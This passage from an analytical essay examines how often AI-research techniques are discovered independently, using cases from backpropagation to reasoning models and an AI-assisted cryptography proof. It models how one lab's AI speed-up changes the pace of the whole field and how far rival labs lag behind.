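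A broader measure counts later applications that the patent office rejected because an earlier patent already covered the idea. Cotropia and Schwartz found that about 14% of 1.4 million patents had blocked at least one claim in a later application between 2008 and 2017. Many of these claims overlapped only partly with the earlier patent, and the applicants could amend them. After adjusting for this, Clancy estimates that later inventors reinvented at most about 8% of patented inventions in a decade. He puts little weight on the figure because some applicants may have copied the earlier invention, and other inventors may have found it in a search and never applied.

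A rate of 3% for papers looks hard to reconcile with the 42% in the simplest chance model. In that model, a 3% rate would mean an average of only 0.06 finders per possible discovery, and 94% of possible discoveries would never be made. A better explanation is that the average differs greatly between discoveries. The historical lists consist largely of important discoveries, while the surveys and databases also include ordinary work that few other people were trying to do.

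Hill and Stein found direct evidence that important work attracts more competition. In their data, papers on proteins with several discoverers received 26 citations over five years, compared with 17 for the others. Being part of a race might itself attract attention, but they also predicted each protein's importance from facts available before anyone began work on it. Far more teams worked on proteins with higher predicted importance, and the most popular group of similar proteins received almost 50 times as many submissions as the typical group.

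Clancy concludes that ideas have many backups when people can see they will be important, but few when their importance becomes clear only later. A method that cuts the cost of training is likely to have many, because every frontier developer wants one. An odd result in an area that nobody else is studying may have no backup, even if it later turns out to matter more.

Periods when scientists were cut off from each other also suggest that researchers with different interests can go a long time without making each other's discoveries. During the First World War, journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger compared the titles of papers from the two sides and found that their subjects became steadily less similar. During the Cold War, Soviet mathematicians developed whole areas that Americans had barely studied. The American mathematician Persi Diaconis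 had been stuck on one problem for 20 years before he asked a Soviet colleague, who knew of a great deal of work on such problems. Neither case shows how long the other side would have taken to find a particular result.

### From a rate to a delay

The field-level comparison depends on how long the next finder would have taken. Clancy converts the rates into rough delays by assuming that the chance of someone else making a discovery is the same every year. If that chance is 2 or 3%, there is a 54 to 67% chance that nobody else makes the discovery within 20 years. If it is 10%, as he thinks might be true of important ideas, the chance that nobody else does falls to 12%.

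Suppose AI brings a lab's discovery forward by s months, and the next independent finder would have made it T months after the lab did. If only this lab gives up AI, and what it does has no effect on the other finder, the field loses s or T months, whichever is smaller. For labs A and B, s was six and T was two, so the field lost two months. Over many discoveries, the average gain to the field from the lab's AI is:

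average gain = ∫₀ˢ P(T > t) dt

To get the field's average gain, we add up, over each moment of the lab's head start s, the chance that nobody else would have found the technique by then. If s is six months and the chance of another finder is 10% a year, the average gain is about 5.8 months, so the field gains nearly as much as the lab. If half of all techniques have a second finder within three months, and the chance of a new finder stays constant, the average gain falls to about 3.2 months. We therefore can't infer much about a six-month head start from even a high rate of multiples over 20 years, unless the second finders tend to arrive within months.

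Estimating these delays only from discoveries known to have been made more than once would make rivals look closer than they are. Suppose a lab keeps each of 100 techniques secret for six months, and a rival independently finds 20 of them in that time. The average delay for those 20 is about three months. For the other 80, we know only that the delay would have been longer than six months, because after that the rival could read about the technique. If the rival's chance of success is the same every month, the median delay across all 100 is about 19 months. This estimate requires the date of each discovery and the date when rivals could have learned of it, including for techniques that no rival found.

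Delays between a discovery and its rediscovery may also be shorter in a field where every lab uses AI than they were before researchers had it. If AI doubles the speed of every search, a rival who would have been a year behind is only six months behind.

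## Simultaneous discovery in machine learning

Machine-learning researchers usually post a paper online as soon as they finish it, often months before a conference publishes it. The posts are dated, so we can often measure the gap between two discoveries in days. The techniques below are well-known cases, not a random sample, so we can't use them to estimate how often multiple discovery happens. But they show how soon someone else can make the same discovery, and how hard it can be to tell whether they made it independently.

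### Techniques with more than one finder

Backpropagation calculates how much each adjustable number in a neural network contributed to an error, so that a program can correct them all. Seppo Linnainmaa set out the underlying method in a 1970 thesis about rounding errors, without applying it to neural networks. Paul Werbos developed it again in his 1974 thesis at Harvard. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it famous in October 1986, and they noted that David Parker and Yann LeCun had independently found variants. The 1986 work came sixteen years after Linnainmaa's thesis, but only about a year after similar work by others who were trying to train neural networks in the mid-1980s.

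Later cases are much closer together in time. A variational autoencoder learns to compress data, such as images, into a few numbers and to generate new examples from numbers like these. Diederik Kingma and Max Welling posted the method on 20 December 2013. Danilo Rezende and colleagues at DeepMind posted theirs 27 days later, and Kingma and Welling added a note to their paper saying that the other team had worked independently.

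Another pair of papers dealt with all-or-nothing choices, such as picking one word from a list. These are awkward for neural networks, which learn through many small adjustments. On 2 November 2016, Chris Maddison and colleagues posted a smooth approximation to such choices, which they called the Concrete distribution. Eric Jang and colleagues posted the same approximation the next day under the name Gumbel-softmax.

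In late 2014, at least four groups taught a computer to describe photographs by joining a network that recognises images to one that writes sentences. Junhua Mao and colleagues at Baidu and UCLA posted their paper first, on 4 October. Ryan Kiros and colleagues in Toronto followed on 10 November, Oriol Vinyals and colleagues at Google on 17 November, and Andrej Karpathy and Fei-Fei Li at Stanford on 7 December.

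These groups had read the same papers, including new work on translating sentences with neural networks, so they may not have been independent. But the field-level comparison depends only on whether the others would have succeeded without the first group. Shared reading doesn't count against that, because the earlier papers would have existed anyway.

In 2022, three teams found closely related ways to generate images by learning a smooth path from random noise to a picture. Xingchao Liu and colleagues posted "rectified flow" on 7 September, Michael Albergo and Eric Vanden-Eijnden "stochastic interpolants" on 30 September, and Yaron Lipman and colleagues "flow matching" on 6 October.

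The shortest of these gaps between papers may understate the time between the discoveries. All three teams presented their work at ICLR, which had a submission deadline in late September. The Concrete and Gumbel-softmax papers also went to ICLR, in a year when the deadline was 4 November. Two teams could have made their discoveries months apart, one in the spring and the other in the autumn, and still posted their papers within a day of each other in the week of the deadline.

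### Independent discovery and fast following

On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before answering a question. OpenAI had trained it to do this by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and the training program strengthens whatever led to good results. On 20 January 2025, 130 days later, the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI released R1 and Kimi k1.5, which they had trained in a similar way. DeepSeek had already shown a preview in November.

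Both companies knew about o1. OpenAI had kept its method secret and hidden the model's full reasoning from users, but it had announced that reinforcement learning on chains of reasoning worked, and that results kept improving with more training and more time to think. Such an announcement can prompt rivals to start searching, so without OpenAI the field would probably have waited longer than 130 days.

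Still, DeepSeek did more than copy. In February 2024, seven months before o1 appeared, it published the reinforcement learning algorithm it later used for R1. OpenAI's announcement of o1 also left out the training recipe. DeepSeek's researchers describe trying two more complicated approaches, scoring each step of the reasoning and searching through many partial answers, before they settled on rewarding mainly correct final answers. Moonshot arrived at a similarly simple recipe. Mark Chen, a research leader at OpenAI, wrote publicly that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1.

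DeepSeek followed OpenAI in choosing the goal but worked out at least part of the method itself. DeepSeek and Moonshot also seem to have made their discoveries independently of each other. Without R1, the field would still have had a published description of such a method on the same day, although Moonshot did not release its model for others to run.

OpenAI's release date for o1 is also a poor guide to when it made the discovery. Reuters reported in November 2023 that OpenAI had a project called Q*, which some staff thought promising because it could solve mathematical problems. If that work led to o1, as later reports suggested, OpenAI may have had the central idea about 14 months before R1 came out.

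### Techniques without a near twin

Almost all of today's large language models use a design called the transformer. Older networks, such as the LSTM, processed text one word at a time. A transformer relates every word directly to every other word, so a computer can process a whole passage at once during training. Ashish Vaswani and colleagues, most of them at Google, posted the design on 12 June 2017. No other group is known to have published the same design around that time.

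A month before the transformer was published, Jonas Gehring and colleagues at Facebook posted a partial substitute, a translation system that used a different kind of network but also avoided reading one word at a time. It did much the same job at the time, but developers built their later language models on the transformer, so the substitute may not have served as well for long.

With diffusion models, the delay came after publication. In March 2015, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues proposed adding noise to an image step by step until nothing recognisable is left, and training a network to reverse the process. Yang Song and Stefano Ermon reached a closely related method by another route in July 2019. In June 2020, five years after the original idea was published, Jonathan Ho and colleagues used it to produce images good enough to compete with those from the best alternatives.

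A third case concerns how to divide computing power between making a model larger and training it on more text. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published a rule in January 2020 that favoured larger models. In March 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind showed that developers should increase both in equal proportion, a finding named Chinchilla after the model they trained to demonstrate it.

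Here we can check what rivals knew without relying on their papers, because the models they built show which rule they were using. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion adjustable numbers and learned from about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). In 2021 Microsoft and Nvidia trained a model three times as large on slightly less text. Chinchilla had only 70 billion adjustable numbers but learned from 1.4 trillion tokens, and it outperformed much larger models. It seems that for 26 months either no major developer had found the better rule or none had acted on it.

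| Technique | First published | Next finder | Gap | Did the later group know of the earlier one? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | Linnainmaa, 1970 | Werbos, 1974; Rumelhart and colleagues, 1986 | 4 and 16 years | Apparently not |
| Variational autoencoder | Kingma and Welling, 20 Dec 2013 | Rezende and colleagues, 16 Jan 2014 | 27 days | Not while doing the work |
| Neural image captioning | Mao and colleagues, 4 Oct 2014 | Three groups, 10 Nov to 7 Dec 2014 | 5 to 9 weeks | Some did by the time they posted |
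| Concrete / Gumbel-softmax | Maddison and colleagues, 2 Nov 2016 | Jang and colleagues, 3 Nov 2016 | 1 day | Not while doing the work |
| Flow matching and relatives | Liu and colleagues, 7 Sept 2022 | Two groups, 30 Sept and 6 Oct 2022 | 23 and 29 days | Apparently not while doing the work |
| Reasoning by reinforcement learning | OpenAI, 12 Sept 2024 | DeepSeek and Moonshot, 20 Jan 2025 | 130 days | Yes |
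| Diffusion models | Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, Mar 2015 | Song and Ermon, July 2019; Ho and colleagues, June 2020 | Over 4 and 5 years | Ho and colleagues built on it |
| Transformer | Vaswani and colleagues, 12 June 2017 | None known | – | – |
| Chinchilla rule | Hoffmann and colleagues, Mar 2022 | None known | – | – |

### Whether the most important techniques have backups

The last two rows of the table are disproportionately important. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) estimated how much computing power different techniques saved in training language models between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models with and without various techniques, then extrapolated the results to the amount of computing power leading developers used in 2023. They took some figures from earlier studies and calculated the effect of the Chinchilla rule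 mathematically.

By this estimate, the techniques together made training about 3,360 times as efficient. The switch from LSTMs to early transformers contributed a factor of 352, the Chinchilla rule contributed 3.7, and everything else contributed about 2.6. Because these factors multiply, Gundlach and colleagues compare their logarithms:

(log 352 + log 3.7) / log 3,360 ≈ 88%

If that is right, most of the measured gain came from two changes that no one else is known to have discovered independently at about the same time. The transformer may fit Clancy's point about ideas whose importance becomes clear only later, because its advantage is hard to see in a small experiment. In experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, a transformer needed about an eighth of the computing power of an LSTM to reach one level of performance, and about a twenty-ninth to reach a better one. They estimate that the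 advantage was about 77-fold at the computing scale of 2017 and 352-fold at that of 2023. A rival who tried something similar on a small model might have seen a modest improvement and dropped the idea.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) raises the further possibility that researchers developed techniques that work well at large scale because they were using more and more computing power. In that case, other companies growing at the same rate would have run into the same problems and looked for similar solutions. One of them could have invented the transformer, but we can't see this because nobody needed to invent it again once Google had published it. The Chinchilla rule doesn't settle the matter either. Developers were spending heavily on large models and so had a strong reason to look for a better rule, but DeepMind still took more than two years to publish one.

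Gundlach and colleagues also compared the transformer with a plain LSTM, leaving out later improvements to that design, so the figure of 352 doesn't measure what the world would have lost without the transformer. Without transformers, researchers would presumably have put much more work into LSTMs or into networks like Facebook's. The estimate is a long extrapolation, since the largest model in their experiments had 29 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than GPT-3. The two large changes still made up most of the gain when they assumed a 25% larger or smaller difference in how the LSTM and the transformer improve with scale.

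Their accounting stops in 2023 and leaves out reasoning models. They cite an estimate by Anson Ho and Arden Berg that the move to reasoning was worth as much as a tenfold increase in training compute. Rivals matched that technique within months, but only after OpenAI had announced that it worked. The largest gains on record therefore include two techniques that no one else is known to have discovered independently and one that rivals matched quickly, which is too few cases for a general rule.

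### What the published record misses

Companies often do not publish the techniques most relevant to an AI R&D threshold. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, in March 2023, gave no details of the model's size, design or training method, citing competition and safety. If two companies find the same technique and keep it secret, it will not appear in a table like the one above. If a university group later publishes it, the group will seem to be the only one that found it. Chen's remark about DeepSeek is unusual because someone at a company confirmed that a rival's published ideas matched the company's own unpublished ones.

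Secrecy probably hides real simultaneous discoveries more often than it creates false ones, but it can make copying look like independent discovery. An engineer who changes jobs can bring an idea along without anyone outside the two companies knowing. When the second company announces the technique, outsiders count two independent discoveries instead of one.

Simultaneous discoveries are hard to count, even among published papers. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) describes a method that maps papers according to the later research that builds on them. Two papers that announced the same discovery tend to end up next to each other, as the papers that proposed the Higgs mechanism in physics did. The researchers checked 80 highly cited candidates by hand and found that 34 were independent discoveries and 30 came from authors who had spread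 one finding over several papers.

*Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Huang, 2026) applied the approach to 36,113 papers submitted to ICLR between 2017 and 2025. Among 162 candidates, it found only four pairs on the same topic, a much lower rate than in physics. But the map used only citations between ICLR papers, and Huang could find citation records for just 77% of the submissions. If one twin went to another conference, as happened with the variational autoencoder, the method would miss the pair. Still, most machine-learning papers, like most papers elsewhere, may have no close twin.

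### Two proofs from the same AI model

On 23 July 2026, two teams posted proofs of the same quantum cryptography result three hours and 18 minutes apart. Both credited the core ideas to the same AI model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra. The result has nothing to do with training AI, but this is an unusually well-documented case of simultaneous discovery with the same AI.

The problem concerns unclonable encryption, which hides a message in a quantum state because nobody can perfectly copy an unknown one. Suppose an attacker intercepts the encrypted message and divides it between two accomplices who can't communicate, and both then learn the key. The encryption is secure if they can't both recover the message much more often than they could by guessing. When the message is a single bit (a 0 or a 1), they can both be right half the time by agreeing in advance to guess 0.

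According to UCSB's *An Open Quantum Encryption Problem, Solved Twice in One Day*, an account from the University of California, Santa Barbara, earlier methods were either inefficient or secure only under extra assumptions. The new scheme avoids both problems. Ananth, Ragavan and Sahai (2026), in *Unconditional Unclonable Encryption*, the paper into which the two teams later merged their work, prove that if the bit is hidden in n quantum bits, then:

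chance that both recover it ≤ ½ + ½ √(2ⁿ / (4ⁿ − 1))

With 20 quantum bits, Bob and Charlie can do better than guessing by at most about 0.05 percentage points.

Seyoon Ragavan, a doctoral student at MIT, and Amit Sahai, a professor at UCLA, had both heard the open problem at a talk at the Simons Institute in Berkeley earlier that month. Ragavan had tried to solve it a couple of years before and failed. This time he had the model work in two-hour stretches and checked its progress after each, according to Scientific American's *Two research efforts gave AI the same open problem*. *Efficient Unclonable Encryption from Pauli Eigenstates* (Ragavan, 2026) reports that the first few rounds gave only weaker results. He pushed the model towards a simpler type of argument, and it produced a complete proof in the sixth round.

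Sahai worked with Prabhanjan Ananth at UC Santa Barbara. They used a system built at UCLA that has AI models propose solutions and then criticise them. They submitted their paper at 10:35 a.m. California time, and Ragavan submitted his that afternoon. Neither team knew about the other. The overlap came to light because Ragavan had sent his proof to a friend, Yao-Ting Lin, who heard about the other proof in a meeting with Ananth.

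The two results were more alike than those in most of the historical cases. Ragavan describes the constructions and proofs as essentially identical except for presentation and one intermediate step, which the teams proved differently.

A third group was also close. Botteron, Designolle and Fawzi, who wrote *Pauli Encodings & Unclonable Encryption* (2026), had been studying the same family of encryption schemes since May, with some help from the older GPT-5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.5. They had independently considered the exact scheme that Ragavan used, but could prove only part of its security. Botteron had also worked with Anne Broadbent and others on a very similar scheme, published earlier in July. Ananth told Scientific American that he was about to post his paper when he remembered having seen the scheme before.

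If only Ragavan had lacked the AI model, the field would have had the result at the same time, and if only Ananth and Sahai had lacked it, the result would have come three hours and 18 minutes later. If nobody had had the model, the field might have waited for Botteron's group or someone else to complete a proof, and nobody knows how long that would have taken. This is an extreme case of the overdetermination problem, in which the gap between finders is almost no help in estimating how much time the AI saved.

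On 19 August, Coladangelo, Liu and Xie (2026) submitted *Unclonable encryption from BB84 states*, which proves that a simpler scheme also works. They too used GPT-5.6, and they included both July papers in their prompts. The model first proved what they asked, and the paper reports that it then found a second proof when they suggested a different approach. This was fast following, since it depended on the earlier papers. It took 27 days, the same as the gap between the two independent papers on the variational autoencoder, so the length of a gap alone doesn't distinguish fast following from independent discovery.

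### What a shared model does to independence

When a company releases a more capable model, everyone stuck on a problem can retry it with that model in the same week. Ananth told Scientific American that he had expected overlaps, because "everybody has access to it." A shared model can also lead people to the same answer even if they use it differently, as happened with Ragavan's supervised sessions and the UCLA system.

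But one pair of papers can't show how much the shared model mattered. *When Two Cryptographers Independently Confirm a Break, Ask Which Model They Used* (Ivezic, 2026) points out that a problem with one natural solution would produce the same pattern. Another case from that July suggests that different models can lead to different methods. According to *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, while a separate team using GPT-5.6 attacked the same scheme with a different mathematical method. Even so, if one team had failed, the field could still have got an attack on HAWK from the other.

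A made-up example shows how sharing a model could affect the number of multiples. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of being able to find a given technique, and if it can, each lab using it has a 90% chance of finding the technique. Each lab's overall chance is then 18%. If two labs use separate models with unrelated abilities and one lab finds the technique, the other lab's chance is still 18%. If they share a model, the first lab's success shows that the model can find the technique, so the other lab's chance is 90%.

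The shared model also lowers the chance that at least one lab finds the technique, from about 33% with separate models to about 20%. Labs that rely on the same model may therefore duplicate each other's discoveries more often and make fewer distinct discoveries between them. Models from different companies fall somewhere between these extremes, because the companies train them on much of the same text.

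Ivezic makes a similar argument about mistakes. In 2024 a researcher claimed to have found a quantum algorithm that threatened several new encryption standards, and two people independently found the error within eight days. If both had relied on the same AI model, he argues, their agreement would have been weaker evidence, because they might have shared its blind spots. Likewise, if several labs use the same model to help test a technique and all reject it, their agreement is weaker evidence that the technique doesn't work.

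It is less clear how often frontier developers will be in the position of the two cryptography teams. A proof needs no experiments, and a computer can check it if someone writes it in a suitable formal language, as Ragavan did for his main results. But to find out whether a training method works, researchers have to train models, sometimes very large ones. Frontier developers also tend to use their own models, including some they have not released, on problems they don't discuss in public. Such overlaps seem more likely among universities and smaller companies, which often use the same public models to work on published problems.

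No comparable pair of papers is well known within AI research itself. The nearest precedent is older and involved much simpler automation. In 2017, Prajit Ramachandran and colleagues at Google ran an automated search for better activation functions, the small formulas that a network applies to its intermediate results. The best one they found, which they called Swish, was in its simplest form a function that two earlier papers had proposed. We know about the overlap because everyone involved published. If two frontier developers had used AI to find the same training method this year, both would have had good reason to keep it secret.

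## How one lab's speed-up changes the pace of the field

The example of Labs A and B assumes fixed discovery dates. In practice, nobody knows how long a search will take, and a lab without AI may get lucky and find the technique first. We therefore need a model with random search times to estimate how one lab's AI changes the pace of the whole field.

### A race between four labs

Suppose four equally good labs are looking for the same technique. Each has the same chance of finding it in any month, however long it has already searched, and would need 12 months on average if it were the only lab looking. With all four searching, the first discovery comes after 3 months on average.

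Now one lab gets an AI that doubles its chance per month. The four labs together search as fast as five labs without AI, so the first discovery comes after 12/5 = 2.4 months, which is 1.25 times as fast. If all four labs double their chances, it comes after 1.5 months. More generally, if a lab does a share s of all the search and AI multiplies its rate of discovery by m, then:

speed-up of the first discovery = 1 + s(m − 1)

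| The lab's share of all search | AI doubles its rate | AI quadruples its rate | AI raises its rate tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| 25% | 1.25 | 1.75 | 3.25 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 2.5 | 5.5 |

The lab's own expected search falls from 12 months to 6, but the field gains only 0.6 months on average, because the AI often makes no difference to the date of the first discovery. The AI doubles the lab's chance of making the discovery each month. The added search is a fifth of all search in the field, so it produces the first discovery one time in five. In those cases the field would otherwise have waited another 3 months on average, and a fifth of 3 months is 0.6.

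Measuring the speed-up by the runner-up's date gives a different answer again. When the lab with AI wins, the other three, if they have no AI, need 4 more months on average (12/3). That is how much time the field would have lost if the winning lab had not existed, but without AI that lab would still have been searching. Half of its wins would have come at the same time anyway and the other half 3 months later, so its AI saved the field an average of 1.5 months per win.

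If the labs publish each technique immediately and move on to the next together, each lab that doubles its rate adds a quarter of the field's original pace. The field's pace rises from 1 to 1.25, 1.5, 1.75 and 2 as each lab speeds up. These contributions add up to the total speed-up, unlike the months saved on a single technique.

The m in this formula is a lab's rate of discovery, which rises by less than its researchers' productivity, as in Cotra's calculation. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, gives labour slightly more weight than Cotra does in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. Its discoveries rise with researchers' speed to the power 0.55, while Cotra's rise with the square root. If researchers work four times as fast with the same chips, m is 4^0.55, or about 2.15. (Redwood doubts that Anthropic's staff had become that fast.) If that lab did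 a quarter of the field's search, the field would find techniques about 1.29 times as fast. If techniques supply two-thirds of AI progress, as Redwood assumes, the field would progress about 1.19 times as fast overall.

Redwood's answer is 1.75, because it applies the factor of 2.15 to all new techniques. That figure is right for a lab that invents everything it uses but too high for one that also learns from others. The exponent is also uncertain. Redwood considers values from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible, which puts m between 1.5 and 2.6.

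### Where the formula goes wrong

This result depends heavily on the assumption of a constant monthly chance. If each of the four labs needed exactly 12 months, doubling one lab's speed would bring the first discovery forward to month 6. The field would move twice as fast, although only one of the four labs had AI. If the lab with AI had been a slow one that needed 24 months, doubling its speed would only bring it level with the others, and the field would gain nothing. Most research probably falls between a constant chance and a fixed duration, since having the right idea takes luck while building and testing it takes a more predictable amount of work.

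A lab's share of the search also depends on how much the techniques it is looking for cost to test. Researchers often need large experiments to find out whether a technique works at scale. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. A few rich companies may therefore do almost all of the useful search for techniques that are expensive to test. University groups and smaller companies also contribute to the search for cheaper ones, and a shortage of chips gives them a reason to try risky ideas that would save computing power.

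If all four labs rent the same AI model, an improvement in it reaches all of them at once, so we can't treat it as one lab's advantage. If the model also gives them all the same answers, the four labs together search no faster than one would alone.

The labs may also all be waiting for something that none of them can speed up. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* illustrates this with a deliberately extreme formula:

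capability = min(A, T) × T

Here A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computing power used in training. Once A exceeds T, better algorithms add nothing until training runs use more computing power. Under this formula, even if a lab used AI to find techniques ten times as fast, the field would still have to wait for more chips.

### Duplicated effort

Growth economists have long assumed that doubling the number of researchers may less than double the number of discoveries. In the model that Charles Jones published in 1995, the rate of new discoveries is:

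new discoveries per year = L^λ × A^(1 − β)

L is the amount of research labour and A is the level of technology. The constant β allows for ideas becoming harder to find as technology advances. The constant λ (lambda) measures how much additional researchers contribute, and Jones lets it fall below 1 because people working at the same time sometimes duplicate each other's work. If λ is 0.5, twice as many researchers make only 1.41 times as many discoveries. With the same λ, if one of four equal labs doubles its effort, total research effort rises by 25% and discoveries rise by about 12%.

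In the four-lab race, λ is 1 because the labs publish immediately, so nobody keeps looking for a technique that someone has already found. λ would not be 1 if the labs kept their discoveries secret. Suppose they need a long series of techniques, each as hard to find as the first. Each lab gets four techniques a year if they all publish, but only one if they all keep their discoveries secret, because each lab then has to find everything itself and the field does the same work four times.

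Suppose four labs each find one technique a year, and AI doubles the pace of one lab's search. If the labs publish, the number of new techniques available to every lab rises from four a year to five. If they don't, the lab with the AI goes from one a year to two, and the others' pace doesn't change. The same AI therefore raises a secretive lab's pace by 100% and a sharing lab's by 25%, though the sharing lab is still much faster.

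The analysis so far has assumed that labs don't react to each other, but economic models of patent races include such reactions. In Glenn Loury's 1979 model, each firm decides how much to invest in a race like this one, and only the first to succeed gets the prize. Each firm considers its own chance of winning but ignores that part of this chance comes at its rivals' expense, so firms invest more than would be best for society. Partha Dasgupta and Eric Maskin found in 1987 that firms also tend to choose projects too similar to their rivals'. A second success at the same time adds little for society, but the firm that achieves it may still take the prize.

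If AI labs behave like this, one lab's speed-up could make its rivals give up, or it could make them spend more, in which case the field would speed up by more than the formula predicts. When labs pursue similar projects, more rivals are close to making the same discovery, so taking AI away from any one lab delays the field less. The comparison with patents is imperfect, because the loser of a patent race may be unable to use its own invention, while an AI lab that comes second can normally still train its next model with the technique.

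### A feedback loop in one lab or in all of them

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* examines how strong the feedback loop between better AI and faster research must be to keep progress accelerating with no growth in staff or chips. Its rough calculation starts from an estimate that algorithms become about three times as efficient each year while research effort also triples, so in the long run 1% more research effort gives 1% more efficiency. A 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the ECI score, so the loop sustains itself if each ECI point raises research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

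The paper compares this with a survey in which Anthropic's staff put their productivity gain from AI at about fourfold, after models had improved by 16 points. That is about 9% per point (ln 4 / 16), which is below the threshold even though it is based on a figure the paper describes as very likely an overestimate. In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's nine authors call the calculation "very loose" and a first draft.

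The calculation combines figures for the field with figures for one company. The tripling of efficiency is an estimate for language models in general, the staff growth figure is from several leading labs, and the fourfold gain is from Anthropic alone. The model also has no term for techniques that pass from one lab to another. This omission matters little if the model describes the whole field, but a single lab gets some of its progress from its rivals.

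Suppose half of the techniques Anthropic uses come from outside. A 1% rise in Anthropic's own research effort would then improve its algorithms by only half as much as the calculation assumes, and the threshold for a loop inside Anthropic alone would double to about 31% per point. If AI helps every lab equally, the threshold returns to 15%, but we would then have to compare it with the average gain across all labs, which nobody has measured.

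Spending on chips also affects one lab differently from the whole field. In the paper, the variable for economic output can represent either a country's GDP or one AI firm's revenue. A firm with better models earns more and buys more chips, which the paper notes it can do without much effect on their price. If every firm tried this at once, they would bid against each other for the same chips. Some of the leader's speed-up would then come from chips that its rivals could no longer get, and the field would gain less than the leader.

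### When the field follows the leader

Techniques usually reach other labs after some delay, neither at once nor never. The simplest way to model this is to assume that a follower always has the capability that the leader had d months earlier:

follower's capability now = leader's capability d months ago

Suppose the leading lab scores 150 on the ECI and gains 15 points a year, while a follower is four months behind at 145. In month 0, AI doubles the leader's pace to 30 points a year. The last column of the table shows a rival that also starts at 145 but learns nothing from the leader and keeps gaining 15 points a year.

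| Month | Leader | Follower with a four-month delay | Rival that learns nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 145 | 145 |
| 4 | 160 | 150 | 150 |
| 12 | 180 | 170 | 160 |
| 24 | 210 | 200 | 175 |

If rivals follow the leader at a fixed delay, they also speed up once that delay has passed. For the first four months after the leader speeds up, the follower is still matching the leader's older, slower progress. After that, it also gains 30 points a year. It is still four months behind, but the gap has doubled from 5 points to 10.

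After a year, the rival that learns nothing is 20 points behind. At its own pace, it would need 16 months to reach the leader's current level, compared with 4 at the start, so the leader's year at double pace has added a year to its lead. If we instead count back to when the leader passed the rival's current level of 160, the lead is only eight months. Most published estimates measure the lead this second way, so they understate how long a slower rival would take to catch up.

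The effect on the field's pace depends on which lab speeds up. If the lab at 145 doubles its pace and the leader does not, the most capable models improve no faster until the two labs draw level after four months.

A lab that shares its techniques also has a harder time doubling its pace. In the race between four labs that publish everything, doubling one lab's search speed raises its pace by only a quarter. To double its pace, it would have to search five times as fast (1 + ¼ × 4 = 2). If a lab's pace has doubled, either the speed of its own research has much more than doubled or it is using many techniques that its rivals don't have.

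### Why there is a delay

According to the Epoch essay, techniques spread as researchers gossip, change jobs and reconstruct other people's methods from public information. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Hiring seems to matter well beyond the leading labs. In *AI Spillover is Different*, Wang, Feng and Sun (2025) traced the movement of AI workers among more than 16,000 American companies and found that firms gain substantially from other firms' investments in AI. Their results concern companies' productivity, not how many months a training method takes to get from one frontier lab to another.

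A lab can also train its model on a stronger model's answers, a method often called distillation. Epoch's author thinks this may let a lab reach similar abilities with several times less computing power, though he calls the evidence patchy. Distillation works less well for small models. On a set of hard science questions, DeepSeek's R1 scored 71.5%, while models trained on its answers scored 62.1% with 32 billion parameters and 33.8% with 1.5 billion.

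Even if rivals understood a new technique on the day it came out, they would still have to train a model with it, which might take three months. AI may not shorten the training much, and a leader working at double pace gains twice as many points during that time.

The delay could also get longer. Epoch's author expects that companies with more chips will be able to run more copies of the best models on their own research, which could widen the gap in capability even if the gap in computing power stays the same. Followers that can rent the leader's model would get some of the same help.

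### How far behind the others are

The best-measured delay is for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Epoch AI found that between January and May 2026, the best open-weight models were on average four months and 8 ECI points behind the best closed models. From 2023 to October 2025, the average delay was three months. The delay has therefore been fairly steady, as the fixed-delay model assumes, but most of that period came before the speed-up that METR reported at Anthropic.

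The four-month figure uses a generous test, under which an open model counts as having caught up unless the closed one is significantly better. If the open model has to score higher, the average delay is six months. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it came out in April 2026, below the 153.5 that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored five months earlier. But Kimi's true score could plausibly be anywhere from 148 to 159, so it may not have been behind Gemini 3 Pro.

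The choice of test also affects what we can infer about pace. A gain of eight points in four months would be 24 points a year, which looks like a large acceleration, but the same gain in six months is 16 a year, close to the trend of the last few years.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, measured how far leading open-weight models are behind the frontier in hacking skills alone. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, puts the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. On short tasks, Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. On long simulated attacks, it was about level with a model released nearly seven months earlier, though AISI considers that comparison weaker because it rests on fewer tests.

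AISI warns against applying these results to other abilities and says they don't predict whether open models will match the large jump in hacking ability that closed models made in April 2026. The Decoder reports that in a later test by AISI and its American counterpart, Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but was still far behind the leading American models.

Chinese models have been further behind than open-weight models in general. Epoch AI found that since 2023 they have trailed the best American models by an average of 7 months, with a range of 4 to 14 months.

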